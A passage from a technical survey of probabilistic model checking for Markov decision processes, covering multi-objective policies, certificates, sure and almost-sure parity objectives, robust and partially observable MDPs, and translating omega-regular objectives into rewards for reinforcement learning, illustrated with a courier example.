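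Even compatible objectives can fail when a system switches between policies designed for each. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on graphs without random transitions. In its example, a coffee robot must reach a left office and a right office, with two rooms between them. One policy always heads left and the other always heads right. If the policies alternate at every step, the robot can move back and forth between the two middle rooms forever. If a fair coin picks the policy at each step, the robot almost surely reaches both offices.

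The coin doesn't help if the robot eventually has to stay in one place. Suppose one objective is to eventually stay in the left office forever, and the other is to eventually stay in either office forever. Staying in the left office satisfies both. But if the policy for the second objective heads for the right office, the robot almost surely keeps passing through the middle rooms and violates both.

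Avni and colleagues fix this with conventions that the designers agree on before they know the graph or the objectives. For objectives like these, each policy guesses a path that ends in a suitable cycle, and guesses again whenever the robot leaves that path. If every place is reachable from every other and some path satisfies all the objectives, the guesses almost surely become compatible. For objectives that only require visiting a set infinitely often, the policies only need finite memory. A policy without finite memory, such as one that moves to its target only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, can succeed alone but fail under random turns, because the robot is too rarely in the right place at those steps.

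### Safety against the task

Suppose the courier's road is closed but a mountain path is open. The bridge still leads to the river with probability 0.02. The path leads to post 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a hut, where the courier is safe but can never leave. The designer wants the courier to avoid the river and to patrol the posts forever.

If the courier takes the bridge with probability q and the path otherwise, the probability of avoiding the river is 1 − 0.02q and the probability of patrolling forever is 0.9 + 0.08q. A stricter safety requirement forces q down:

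| Required probability of avoiding the river | Highest allowed q | Best probability of patrolling forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.995 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Each 0.01 increase in the required probability of safety lowers the highest achievable probability for the patrol by 0.04. Requiring safety with probability one lowers the patrol's probability from 0.98 to 0.90. If the designer also requires the courier to avoid the hut almost surely, no policy meets all the requirements.

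An almost-sure safety requirement excludes the bridge however small its risk. If the bridge failed once in a billion crossings, a safety threshold of 0.999999 would let the courier use it every time and patrol with probability almost one. Requiring safety with probability one would still leave only the path, which allows patrolling with probability 0.90. Before requiring probability one, a designer should therefore check how much this would lower the probability of achieving the task and how large a risk it would remove.

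The two middle rows of the table need a randomised policy. Under a deterministic policy, the courier takes either the bridge or the path, and memory doesn't help because the courier is at the depot only once.

### The linear program for several objectives

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008; first version 2007) gave a general method for finding such policies. The method starts from the product of the MDP and an automaton for each property. For every set of properties, it finds states from which some policy satisfies the whole set with probability one. It gives each of these states a new action, "commit to this set", which leads to a final state for that set. The target for property i consists of the final states whose sets include i. The remaining problem is whether a single policy can reach each target with its required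 probability λᵢ.

The algorithm deletes states from which no path leads to a final state, and then solves a linear program. The variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the run takes action a in state s. Let α(s) be one for the initial state and zero for every other state. The constraints are:

- Σₐ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ y(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s) for every state s that is not final
- Σₛ,ₐ y(s, a) · P(s, a, Fᵢ) ≥ λᵢ for every property i with target Fᵢ, where the sum covers the states that are not final
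- y(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The first constraint resembles the flow equation for limit frequencies, but it counts visits before the run commits, and α(s) accounts for the start of the run. The left side of the second constraint is the probability of reaching Fᵢ, because a run enters a final state at most once.

As with limit frequencies, any solution gives a memoryless policy that chooses the actions in each state in proportion to their values of y. For the courier with a safety threshold of 0.99 and a patrol threshold of 0.94, the constraints simplify to

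y(bridge) + y(path) = 1
0.98 · y(bridge) + y(path) ≥ 0.99
0.98 · y(bridge) + 0.9 · y(path) ≥ 0.94

The only solution is 0.5 for each, so the courier tosses a fair coin.

The program covers only memoryless policies for reaching the targets, and Etessami and colleagues prove by contradiction that policies with memory can do no better. The combinations of probabilities that memoryless policies achieve form a convex set, because they come from the solutions of a linear program. Suppose some policy with memory achieved a combination outside this set. Then there would be non-negative weights, one per target, for which this policy had a higher weighted sum of probabilities than every memoryless policy. But the weighted sum is the expected value of a single reward, collected on reaching the targets, and some memoryless policy always maximises such a reward.

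The policy may still need memory in the original MDP to keep to its commitment. Suppose a run in the MDP with g and b must eventually stay in g with probability 0.5 and visit b infinitely often with probability 0.5. A deterministic policy produces a single run, so one of the two probabilities is zero. A memoryless policy that starts in g either never leaves or almost surely visits b infinitely often, so it also fails. The policy therefore has to toss a coin once and remember the result.

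For a fixed list of properties, the method takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. If the properties are LTL formulas, the time is doubly exponential in their length, as it is for a single formula. When every requirement is either "with probability one" or "with probability above zero", a graph search replaces the linear program.

The method also lets engineers verify a system in parts. Suppose component 1 feeds component 2, and they want to show that if component 2's input satisfies φ with probability at least 0.9, its output satisfies ψ with probability at least 0.8. They check whether any input policy gives φ probability at least 0.9 and ψ probability below 0.8. If none does, the claim holds, and they only have to show that component 1's output satisfies φ with probability at least 0.9.

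A designer often wants to see the whole trade-off before choosing thresholds. Etessami and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2, the second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1, and the third reaches each with probability 0.5. Randomising between the actions gives a curve of best combinations with corners at (0.6, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8). In an MDP with n states, the curve for two targets can have about n^(log n) corners, too many to list in polynomial time. Approximating the curve within a factor of 1 + ε takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and 1/ε.

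*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012) approximates the curve by maximising weighted sums of the objectives. With equal weights, the three actions score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the maximum is at the corner (0.5, 0.5). The other corners are found by changing the weights. Each maximisation uses value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate for every state. According to Baier and colleagues, value iteration is faster than linear programming in practice.

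### Certificates that another program can check

Model checkers are complex programs and sometimes contain bugs. Baier and colleagues therefore extend the multi-objective method so that it also produces a certificate, which a simpler program can check without repeating the search. If some policy meets the thresholds for several Rabin objectives, the checker verifies that:

- the listed maximal end components are correct
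- for each set of properties that a component supposedly supports, it contains an end component that, for every property in the set, has a state of G and no state of B for some pair (B, G)
- the expected visit counts satisfy the linear constraints.

To show that the states of a component can all reach each other, the certificate includes a reference state and two numbers for each of the remaining states. One number decreases along some path to the reference state, and the other increases along some path from it. These paths use only actions that cannot leave the component.

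The certificate must also show that no listed component is part of a larger one. It treats each listed component as a group and each remaining state as a group of its own, and gives every group a rank. Every action that can leave a group must have a possible successor in a group of lower rank. This ensures that no end component spans several groups. If one did, it would contain an action that can leave its lowest-ranked group, and that action would have a possible successor in a group of even lower rank. That successor would also belong to the end component, which contradicts the choice of the lowest-ranked group.

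A certificate for a negative answer is longer because it must show that certain properties cannot hold together in a component. The checker goes through every way of choosing one pair from each Rabin objective. The certificate's size is linear in the size of the MDP but exponential in the number of objectives. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether some end component satisfies several Rabin objectives is NP-complete, so short proofs that no such component exists are unlikely in general. Several Streett objectives are easier to combine within a component, since their conjunction is one Streett objective containing all their pairs.

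In tests on 167 benchmark MDPs, certifying the maximal end components added less than 25% to the running time in about 88% of cases. Certifying complete queries often took at most twice as long as answering them, but it took much longer for a few.

Baier and colleagues also compute witnesses. A witness is a part of the MDP that meets the thresholds even if every transition out of it counts as a failure. For the courier who must avoid the river almost surely and patrol with probability 0.9, the depot, the posts and the hut form a witness. It must include the hut because the runs that end there count towards safety. It can leave out the river, which shows an engineer that the policy never relies on the bridge.

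### One objective on every run

Almost-sure satisfaction still permits some runs to fail, so a designer may want to require one objective to hold on every run. Berthon and colleagues look for policies that satisfy one parity objective surely and a second one almost surely or with a threshold probability.

Suppose an operator must flush a pump infinitely often on every run and, almost surely, must flush it by hand only finitely often. A button flushes the pump with probability 0.5 per attempt, and flushing by hand always works. Both requirements are parity objectives, in which the highest number seen infinitely often must be even. For the first, the states just after a flush have the number 2 and the others have 1. For the second, the state just after a flush by hand has the number 3 and the others have 2.

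In round i, the operator tries the button up to i times and flushes by hand if every attempt fails. Each round ends with a flush, so every run satisfies the first objective. The probability of a manual flush in round i is 2⁻ⁱ, and the probability of any manual flush after round n is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the manual flushes almost surely stop eventually. No policy satisfies both objectives surely, because if the button always fails, the operator has to keep flushing by hand to satisfy the first.

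This policy has to count rounds without limit. A finite-memory policy that surely satisfies the first objective can allow at most n failed attempts in a row, for some fixed n. The operator therefore flushes by hand with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ in each round, so manual flushes almost surely happen infinitely often and the second objective has probability zero. Berthon and colleagues use an example with the same structure to prove that infinite memory can be necessary.

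Their algorithm for the almost-sure case looks for what they call ultra-good end components. In an ultra-good end component, the controller has two policies that never leave it:

- a fallback policy, which satisfies the first objective surely and almost surely reaches a state whose number for that objective is even and higher than every odd one in the component
- a main policy, which satisfies both objectives almost surely.

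For the pump, the fallback is to flush by hand and the main policy is to keep pressing the button. The controller follows the main policy for longer and longer stretches, and uses the fallback only after a stretch with no progress on the first objective. Both requirements can be met if and only if some policy satisfies the first objective surely and reaches an ultra-good end component almost surely.

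For thresholds, Berthon and colleagues also use very-good end components, which the controller may have to leave to satisfy the first objective. Suppose flushing by hand breaks the button, and the operator must flush by hand from then on. If the operator allows m + i attempts in round i, the probability of ever flushing by hand is at most 2⁻ᵐ. The second objective can therefore hold with probability arbitrarily close to one, but not with probability one, because the operator has to give up on the button after some finite number of failures. With the sure requirement, limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction differ even in a finite MDP.

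If the controller can reach very-good end components with probability above the threshold, the small loss inside them doesn't matter. If the highest probability of reaching them only equals the threshold, any loss would bring the total below it, so the algorithm has to check whether the controller can reach ultra-good end components with that probability.

Both problems are in NP ∩ coNP, so yes and no answers both have short proofs. They are at least as hard as deciding the winner of a parity game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known when Berthon and colleagues wrote. If the second objective is just to reach a target, finite memory is enough. For a threshold below the best possible probability, the controller can try to reach the target for a fixed number of steps and then switch to a policy that satisfies the parity objective surely.

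*Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (2024) combines one sure parity objective with several targets that a run cannot leave once it reaches them, each with its own probability threshold. The problem remains in NP ∩ coNP if every probability must be strictly above its threshold. If the probabilities may equal their thresholds, the paper's algorithm takes exponential time. Finite memory suffices in both cases.

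*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* obtains similar results for average payoffs over short windows. Deciding whether a strategy can meet a sure requirement together with an almost-sure or limit-sure one takes polynomial time for a fixed window length written in unary, and is in NP ∩ coNP if the length only has to be bounded. Finite memory suffices here too, but in the limit-sure case the memory needed can grow like 1/pⁿ, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability and n is the number of states.

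Sproston (2026), in *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives*, adds clocks that measure real time. Translating such a model into a finite MDP can make it exponentially larger, which raises the complexity. The problem with one sure parity objective and one threshold parity objective is in NEXPTIME ∩ coNEXPTIME, the exponential-time counterpart of NP ∩ coNP. With one sure objective and several reachability thresholds, the algorithm takes doubly exponential time. With only the reachability thresholds, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, even if time must almost surely advance without limit.

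In Sproston's example, a process must leave its starting location before a clock reaches one unit of time. Each attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns the process to the start without resetting the clock. A policy that makes its attempts at ever shorter intervals reaches the goal with probability one. If every attempt fails, however, infinitely many attempts take place within one unit of time, which is physically impossible. The policy is still allowed if time only has to advance without bound almost surely, because the run in which every attempt fails has probability zero. If time has to advance without bound on every run, the policy must give up after finitely many failures, so it can no longer reach the goal with probability one.

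## Unknown probabilities and hidden states, 2008 to 2026

A proof about an MDP applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The 0.02 risk on the courier's bridge is an estimate, probably from a limited set of crossings. An error in that estimate affects the threshold-probability and almost-sure guarantees differently, and a missing transition can invalidate both.

### Wrong numbers

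Under a finite-memory policy, almost-sure satisfaction depends only on the support of the transition probabilities. If a model has the right support but the wrong probabilities, a finite-memory policy that succeeds almost surely in the model therefore also does so in the real system, however large the errors are.

A policy with infinite memory has no such protection, because it can keep an unbounded count. Suppose the courier tosses a coin at a gate until tails has come up more often than heads, then walks through to the posts. The count behaves like the earlier random walk from 1 to 0, so the courier gets through with probability 1 if the coin is fair, but only 2/3 if heads comes up with probability 0.6.

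A threshold guarantee depends on the transition probabilities. With the road closed, raising the bridge's risk from 0.02 to 0.03 lowers the courier's success probability from 0.98 to 0.97, which still meets a threshold of 0.95 but no longer meets one of 0.98.

The probability of success can also change by much more than the error in each transition probability. If the way to the posts crosses 100 planks that each hold with probability 0.999, the courier arrives with probability 0.905. If each plank holds with probability 0.998, the courier arrives with probability 0.819. The result is especially sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Suppose each attempt to wade across a ford leads to the posts with probability 0.001, to the river with probability 0.001, and otherwise back to the bank. The courier then succeeds with probability 0.5. If the probability of reaching the posts is actually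 0.002 per attempt, the courier succeeds with probability 2/3, because each attempt is twice as likely to lead to the posts as to the river.

As long as the support is right, though, sufficiently small errors in the probabilities have small effects. *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) proves that the difference in value tends to zero as the errors do, and gives an asymptotically optimal bound on that difference. For MDPs and turn-based games, it also proves that for every ε there is an error size β such that, if no probability is off by more than β, any deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal in the model is within ε of optimal in the real system. A policy optimised on good estimates is therefore nearly optimal, but a claim that it meets a probability threshold needs a margin for error.

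Chatterjee argues that assuming the correct support is often realistic, because engineers usually know which variables a step can change and have to estimate only how often it changes them.

### A leak in the loop

Suppose the model has the two posts in a safe loop, but in reality the courier falls into the river with probability 0.001 on each lap. In the model, a courier in the loop succeeds with probability one, but the true probability is zero, as when the courier crosses the bridge on every lap. The almost-sure claim is therefore false, as is the claim for any positive threshold, even 0.01.

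Making the leak smaller only delays the loss:

| Leak per lap | Probability of completing 1,000 laps | Laps until half of all couriers are lost | Probability of patrolling forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.368 | about 690 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.905 | about 6,900 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | about 690,000 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | never | 1 |

The probability of completing a fixed number of laps tends to one as the leak shrinks, but with a fixed leak, the probability tends to zero as the number of laps grows. For an infinite task, the second limit is taken first, so the last column is zero for any positive leak and one only when there is no leak. Chatterjee uses a family of Markov chains with this kind of jump to show that continuity fails without the assumption about the support. The transition probabilities converge, but the values still differ by one. No finite number of safe laps can rule out a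 small enough leak, which also limits what an algorithm can learn from samples.

A missing transition matters less outside the loop. If each attempt at the road also has a 0.001 chance of ending in the river, and a 0.499 chance of leaving the courier at the depot, the courier reaches the loop with probability 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998. The almost-sure claim is false again, but a threshold of 0.95 still holds. The risk on the road ends once the courier reaches the posts, whereas a missing transition to the river inside the loop would create a risk on every lap.

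A model can also underestimate the probability of success. If it omits a rescue boat that returns the courier from the river to the depot, it can give a probability of 0.98 when the true value is 1.

### Robust MDPs

A designer who doesn't trust the estimates can use a robust MDP, which replaces each probability distribution with a set of allowed ones. At each step, an adversary sees the controller's action and then picks a distribution from the set. The value is the highest success probability the controller can guarantee against every adversary. If the allowed risk on the bridge ranges from 0.01 to 0.03 and the road is closed, the courier's value is 0.97. If the allowed risk per lap in the loop ranges from zero to 0.001, the value is zero, because the adversary can always choose 0.001.

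Chatterjee, Sen and Henzinger studied omega-regular properties of Markov chains whose transition probabilities are given as intervals in 2008. The 2025 algorithm by Asadi and colleagues decides almost-sure satisfaction for much more general sets of probabilities, which only have to be closed and computable. Closedness matters because the adversary can choose a different probability at every step. If the road's success probability could be any positive number up to 0.5, the adversary could choose 1/4 for the first attempt, 1/16 for the second and so on. The courier would then succeed with probability at most 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3, even though every attempt might work. A closed set either contains zero or has a positive minimum, and if it has a positive minimum, the courier eventually succeeds with probability 1.

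The algorithm never examines the sets directly. It uses two oracles, which are subroutines that answer a yes-or-no question about a state s and a set of states B:

- Does the controller have an action that leads from s to B with positive probability under every allowed distribution?
- For every action in s, does the adversary have an allowed distribution that leads to B with positive probability?

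Asadi and colleagues show how to answer both questions efficiently for common sets of distributions, such as all those within a given distance of an estimate.

From the first oracle the algorithm computes the controller's positive attractor of a target T. It starts with T, adds every state from which the controller can force a positive chance of entering the current set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The second oracle gives the adversary's positive attractor in the same way. To find the states from which the controller reaches T almost surely, the algorithm repeats three steps:

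1. Find the set B of states outside the controller's attractor of T. If B is empty, stop.
2. Compute the adversary's attractor of B.
3. Delete that attractor and every action that might lead into it.

For the courier with both routes open, the result is the same as in the ordinary MDP, as long as no allowed distribution gives the road any chance of leading to the river. If one did, every action at the depot would be risky and the algorithm would delete the depot as well.

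The algorithm may need several rounds. In an example from the paper, a chain of states leads to a dead end, and each state in the chain can stay put or move at random to either the target or the next state. The last state before the dead end can only make the random move, so the first round removes it along with the dead end. Each later round removes one more state, so a longer chain needs more rounds. The algorithm makes at most about n³ oracle calls for n states. When it stops, the controller has a policy with a positive lower bound on the probability of success from every remaining state, and the uniform-threshold lemma raises that bound to one.

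Parity objectives need a recursive version of the algorithm. If the highest number d is even, the algorithm finds the states from which the adversary can avoid d forever. Among these, it recursively finds the states from which the adversary can almost surely make the highest recurring number odd. It deletes those states and the adversary's attractor to them, then repeats until it finds none. The number of oracle calls is polynomial when d is fixed, and a second version reduces the general bound to n^O(log d). Rabin and Streett objectives must first be translated to parity, which can enlarge the model considerably.

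### The experiments

Asadi and colleagues tested the reachability algorithm on 432 instances with a time limit of 60 seconds each. Half came from Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a slippery grid of up to 80 by 80 cells, some of which are holes. The other half came from QComp, a collection of standard verification models, and had at most 10,000 states each. The tests used three ways of measuring the distance between distributions and three sizes of allowed error.

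The new algorithm solved 426 instances. The baseline, which translates the problem into a two-player game and computes a long-run average, solved 81. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the baseline cannot handle one of the distance measures and computes exact averages when the question only requires a yes or no. On the 288 instances that both methods can handle, the new algorithm solved 283 and the baseline 81. On the 81 instances that both solved, the new algorithm took about 0.1 seconds on average and the baseline more than six.

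The parity objective required the agent to alternate forever between resources on the left and right edges of a Frozen Lake grid of up to 50 by 50 cells. The simple recursive algorithm solved all 135 instances, and the version with the better worst-case bound solved 120 of them.

### Thresholds against an adversary

The threshold question for robust MDPs remained open until *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) solved it for sets described by linear inequalities. For these sets, both the controller and the adversary have optimal deterministic memoryless policies.

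For a fixed controller policy, a linear program finds the adversary's best response in polynomial time. Its variables are x(s), the expected number of visits to state s, and f(s, s′), the expected number of moves from s to s′. If the adversary may raise the bridge's risk to at most 0.03, the constraint is f(depot, river) ≤ 0.03 · x(depot), which is linear even though the adversary chooses the probability.

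The algorithm then improves the controller's policy in one of two ways. Where possible, it switches to an action whose worst-case value after one step is higher. The algorithm can get stuck if it only does this. In the MDP with states g and b, a policy that keeps alternating between them has value zero for the objective of eventually staying in g. Staying in g for one step also leads to a state of value zero, so this switch offers no improvement. The algorithm therefore also runs the almost-sure method among states of equal value, which finds that staying in g forever satisfies the objective.

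The algorithm can make exponentially many improvements in the worst case, but it needs only polynomial space. Deciding whether the value reaches a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP and at least as hard as the same question for turn-based stochastic parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Without the adversary, in an ordinary MDP, almost-sure and threshold satisfaction of parity objectives can both be checked in polynomial time.

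The baseline in the tests translated each robust MDP into a game with one adversary move per corner of each allowed set. When the number of possible successors grew with the model, the baseline reached the 120-second time limit at a few hundred states, while the new method solved instances up to about ten times larger. On Frozen Lake, where each action has at most three successors and the sets have few corners, the baseline was about ten times faster.

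### Whether probability one avoids choosing a threshold

Asadi and colleagues argue that even when a probability below one would be acceptable, it is hard to choose an appropriate threshold if the model is simplified and imprecise. Chatterjee and Chmelík made the same argument earlier in *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013). Both papers cite randomised distributed algorithms, where researchers commonly require correctness with probability one.

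The argument is convincing for those algorithms because the program tosses the coins, so the designer knows which outcomes are possible, and a slightly biased coin doesn't change the support. The argument is much weaker for a physical courier. Almost any part can break, so a realistic model includes a small probability of failure on every lap, and the value is zero unless repairs are possible. To obtain an almost-sure guarantee, the designer has to leave some failures out of the model. Treating a risk of 10⁻⁹ per lap as impossible is also a choice of threshold, though a less visible one. A robust MDP at least shows how far the success probability can fall within the stated errors, but the designer still has to decide how much risk to accept.

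### Several possible environments

The adversary in a robust MDP can be too strong. Suppose one of two roads to the posts is permanently blocked and the courier doesn't know which. Alternating between the roads succeeds with probability one. But an adversary who chooses which road to block at every step could always block the one the courier tries, so the robust MDP has value zero.

A multi-environment MDP describes this situation better. It is a finite list of MDPs with the same states and actions, and a single policy has to work in each of them. The controller sees the state but not which MDP it is acting in. Observing a transition rules out every MDP in which that transition is impossible, so the set of candidates can only shrink.

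*A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen, 2024) proves that a policy for an almost-sure Rabin objective needs to remember only this set. But the usual method of treating each Rabin pair separately fails. Suppose a single action keeps the run in state 1 forever in the first environment, but in the second moves it with probability 0.5 per step to state 2, where it stays. One Rabin pair accepts staying in state 1 and the other accepts staying in state 2, so repeating the action succeeds almost surely in both environments. The usual method classifies only state 2 as good, because the run might leave state 1 in the second environment. It then rejects the policy because the run never reaches state 2 in the first environment.

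Suilen's algorithm instead analyses each set of candidate environments separately. It treats every transition that shrinks the set as an exit, checks recursively whether the controller can still succeed after it, and adds the successful exits to the good outcomes of every pair. In the example, moving to state 2 is a successful exit, so the pair for state 1 now accepts both possibilities. Each recursive call handles fewer environments, so the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. The problem is PSPACE-complete in general and can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of environments.

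Limit-sure satisfaction differs from almost-sure satisfaction here, as the deck with a duplicate card shows. If the deck lacks one card, the player can draw and reshuffle until all 51 others have appeared, then name the missing card with probability one. This strategy relies only on which draws are possible, while finding the duplicate relies on how often each card appears, so a biased shuffle could make the player name the wrong card. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that limit-sure satisfaction of parity objectives is also PSPACE-complete. For thresholds, they give an algorithm that approximates the value in doubly exponential space.

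Threshold policies may also need to randomise. If one of two bridges will certainly collapse and the courier gets only one attempt, any fixed choice fails in one environment, but tossing a fair coin guarantees a success probability of 0.5 in both.

### Hidden states

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the controller receives a signal that may not identify the current state. Threshold questions are undecidable for POMDPs, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them correctly, even when the controller receives no information and only chooses a finite sequence of actions. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, recall a stronger result for this case, that even an approximate version of the question is undecidable. For any fixed ε between 0 and 0.5, no algorithm can distinguish models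 in which some sequence succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε from models in which every sequence succeeds with probability at most ε.

It remains decidable, in exponential time, whether a controller can reach a target almost surely. The controller can track the set of states it might be in, and a finite model has only finitely many such sets.

For Rabin objectives, even the almost-sure question is undecidable. The proof starts from any POMDP with a target that a run never leaves and turns it into a game of many rounds. The controller ends a round by announcing that the run is in the target. It wins the round if this is true and loses otherwise, and then a new round starts. In the Rabin pair, B marks lost rounds and G marks ended rounds.

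If policies can reach the target with probability arbitrarily close to one, the controller can lose round i with probability at most 2⁻ⁱ, so it almost surely loses only finitely many rounds. If every policy fails with probability at least some fixed c > 0, then almost surely either some round never ends or the controller loses infinitely many rounds. The Rabin objective can therefore be satisfied almost surely exactly when the target can be reached limit-surely. Limit-sure reachability is undecidable in POMDPs, so almost-sure satisfaction of Rabin objectives is also undecidable.

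Hidden states also make almost-sure satisfaction less robust to errors in the transition probabilities, because it can depend on their values and not only on which transitions are possible. Suppose that in each round the controller tosses a coin as often as it likes and then guesses whether the coin favours heads or tails. If the probability of heads is 0.6 for one coin and 0.4 for the other, the controller can ensure that wrong guesses almost surely stop by making the rounds longer and longer. If both coins are fair, half of its guesses are wrong in the long run, although the same transitions are possible.

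Both difficulties disappear if the policy must have finite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that almost-sure parity is then decidable in exponential time, and argue that this case is the relevant one because real controllers have finite memory. Their upper bound on the memory is 2^(3·d·n) for n states and d priorities, or about 10¹⁸ for ten states and two priorities. Threshold questions remain undecidable even for finite-memory policies.

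The problem is easier in a revealing POMDP, where each visit to a state has a positive probability of revealing that state exactly to the controller. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that optimal policies exist for parity objectives in these models, so limit-sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide. The value equals the highest probability with which the controller can come to know that it is in a state from which almost-sure satisfaction is possible, much as the value in an ordinary MDP equals the highest probability of reaching a good end component. An algorithm can approximate the value in exponential time.

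Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, combine hidden states with uncertain probabilities. They prove that robust POMDPs are equivalent to two-player games with hidden states when each set of allowed distributions is given by a list of its corners. In the game, the adversary picks a corner, and can produce any other distribution in the set by picking corners at random. Known results about these games therefore also apply to robust POMDPs. The table gives the complexity of almost-sure satisfaction, where "exponential" means EXPTIME-complete.

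| Objective | POMDP, any policy | POMDP, finite memory | Robust POMDP, adversary sees the state | Robust POMDP, adversary also sees only signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential | Open |
| Visit a set infinitely often | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential | Open |
| Visit a set only finitely often | Undecidable | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |
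| Any parity objective | Undecidable | Exponential | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Threshold questions are undecidable for all four objectives in both robust models, and Latha and colleagues show that they are undecidable even for the simpler objective of avoiding a bad state. But an exponential-time algorithm can decide whether the controller can avoid that state with probability one, and whether it can do so with probability arbitrarily close to one.

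## Learning policies for these objectives from rewards, 2014 to 2026

The algorithms for robust MDPs need at least an imprecise model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm starts without the transition probabilities. At each step it observes the state, picks an action and receives a number called a reward, and by trial and error it looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. Q-learning, for example, stores an estimate of the future reward for every state-action pair. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair it has just used towards the reward received plus the highest estimate at the next state. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. A model-based algorithm estimates them first and then solves the resulting MDP.

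A Rabin or Streett objective does not define a reward for each step, because no finite part of a run determines whether the run satisfies the objective. Designers therefore have to translate the objective into rewards for single steps. The translation preserves optimality if every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the objective.

The most common way to add up rewards is to discount them, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between zero and one. Suppose the courier receives a reward of 1 on first reaching post 1. The bridge is then worth 0.98γ, and the road is worth 0.5γ + 0.25γ² + 0.125γ³ + …, which equals γ/(2 − γ). With γ = 0.95, the bridge is worth 0.931 and the road 0.905, so the policy with the highest reward takes the bridge and loses one courier in fifty. With γ = 0.99, the road is worth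 more, at 0.980 against 0.970. If the road succeeded only once in a hundred attempts, γ would have to exceed about 0.9998. How large γ must be to give the right answer thus depends on probabilities the algorithm doesn't know.

The main alternative is the average reward per step over an infinite run. It weights early and late rewards equally, but events with limit frequency zero do not affect it.

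### Rewarding a Rabin pair

In a 2014 paper on learning controllers for LTL objectives, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues proposed a way to translate almost-sure satisfaction into rewards. They formed the product of the MDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton, and gave each Rabin pair (B, G) its own reward function. This function assigns a reward of R₊ to each step in G, a penalty of R₋ to each step in B, and zero to every other step.

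Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem as follows. If some policy satisfies the objective with probability one, then there is at least one pair for which every policy that maximises the discounted reward also satisfies it with probability one, provided the ratio R₋/R₊ is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to one.

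The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a memoryless policy maximises the reward for a pair but doesn't satisfy that pair almost surely. With positive probability, its run then ends in a recurrent class (another name for a bottom component of a Markov chain) that contains either a state of B or no state of G. With a discount factor close to one, the policy's reward depends almost entirely on its recurrent classes.

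If the class contains a state of B, the run visits that state with positive frequency, so a large enough penalty makes the policy's average reward negative. A policy that almost surely satisfies the pair has a positive average, which contradicts the first policy's assumed optimality. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so one penalty is large enough for all of them.

If the class contains no state of G, it earns zero, so there is no contradiction. The policy may earn so much in its other recurrent classes that its average is still the highest. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that always produces an accepting transition every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, produces an accepting transition at every step and otherwise never produces one. If each accepting transition earns 1, the averages are 0.1 and 0.5, so the policy that fails half the time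 earns more than the one that always succeeds. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because neither policy visits B. Hahn and colleagues build a small grid world in which the theorem fails for this reason, even though the objective has a single pair with B empty.

The theorem also fails when no single pair can hold almost surely, as in the website example, where lightning destroys one of two servers. Hahn and colleagues use a grid of four cells as their example. An agent can rest in its cell or move, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column otherwise. It starts in one cell, must never enter the diagonally opposite cell, and must eventually stay forever in one of the remaining two.

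Going once and then resting always succeeds. But each remaining corner has its own Rabin pair, and a policy that maximises one pair's reward leaves the other pair's corner and tries again, which risks entering the forbidden cell. It succeeds with probability 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other. With p = 0.5, both are 2/3, so the learned policy fails on a third of runs. According to Hahn and colleagues, Hiromoto and Ushio's 2015 extension of the method has similar problems.

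### A jump at every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues avoid Rabin pairs by using a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, so it has no set B and no choice between pairs. The limit-deterministic kind may be nondeterministic at first but is deterministic once it has taken an accepting transition, much like the automata that Courcoubetis and Yannakakis used.

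In the product, the guess becomes an extra action for the controller. In the MDP with states g and b, suppose the run must eventually stay in g forever. The controller can commit to staying in g at any time. After that, each step in g is an accepting transition, and a move to b leads to a dead end. Committing too early can make a run fail in the product when it would have succeeded in the MDP, but the controller can wait until it reaches an end component where it can stay in g. Hahn and colleagues use a translation for which the product and the MDP always have the same highest success probability.

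The next step turns the Büchi condition into reaching a target:

1. Add a target state t that a run never leaves.
2. Choose a number ζ between zero and one.
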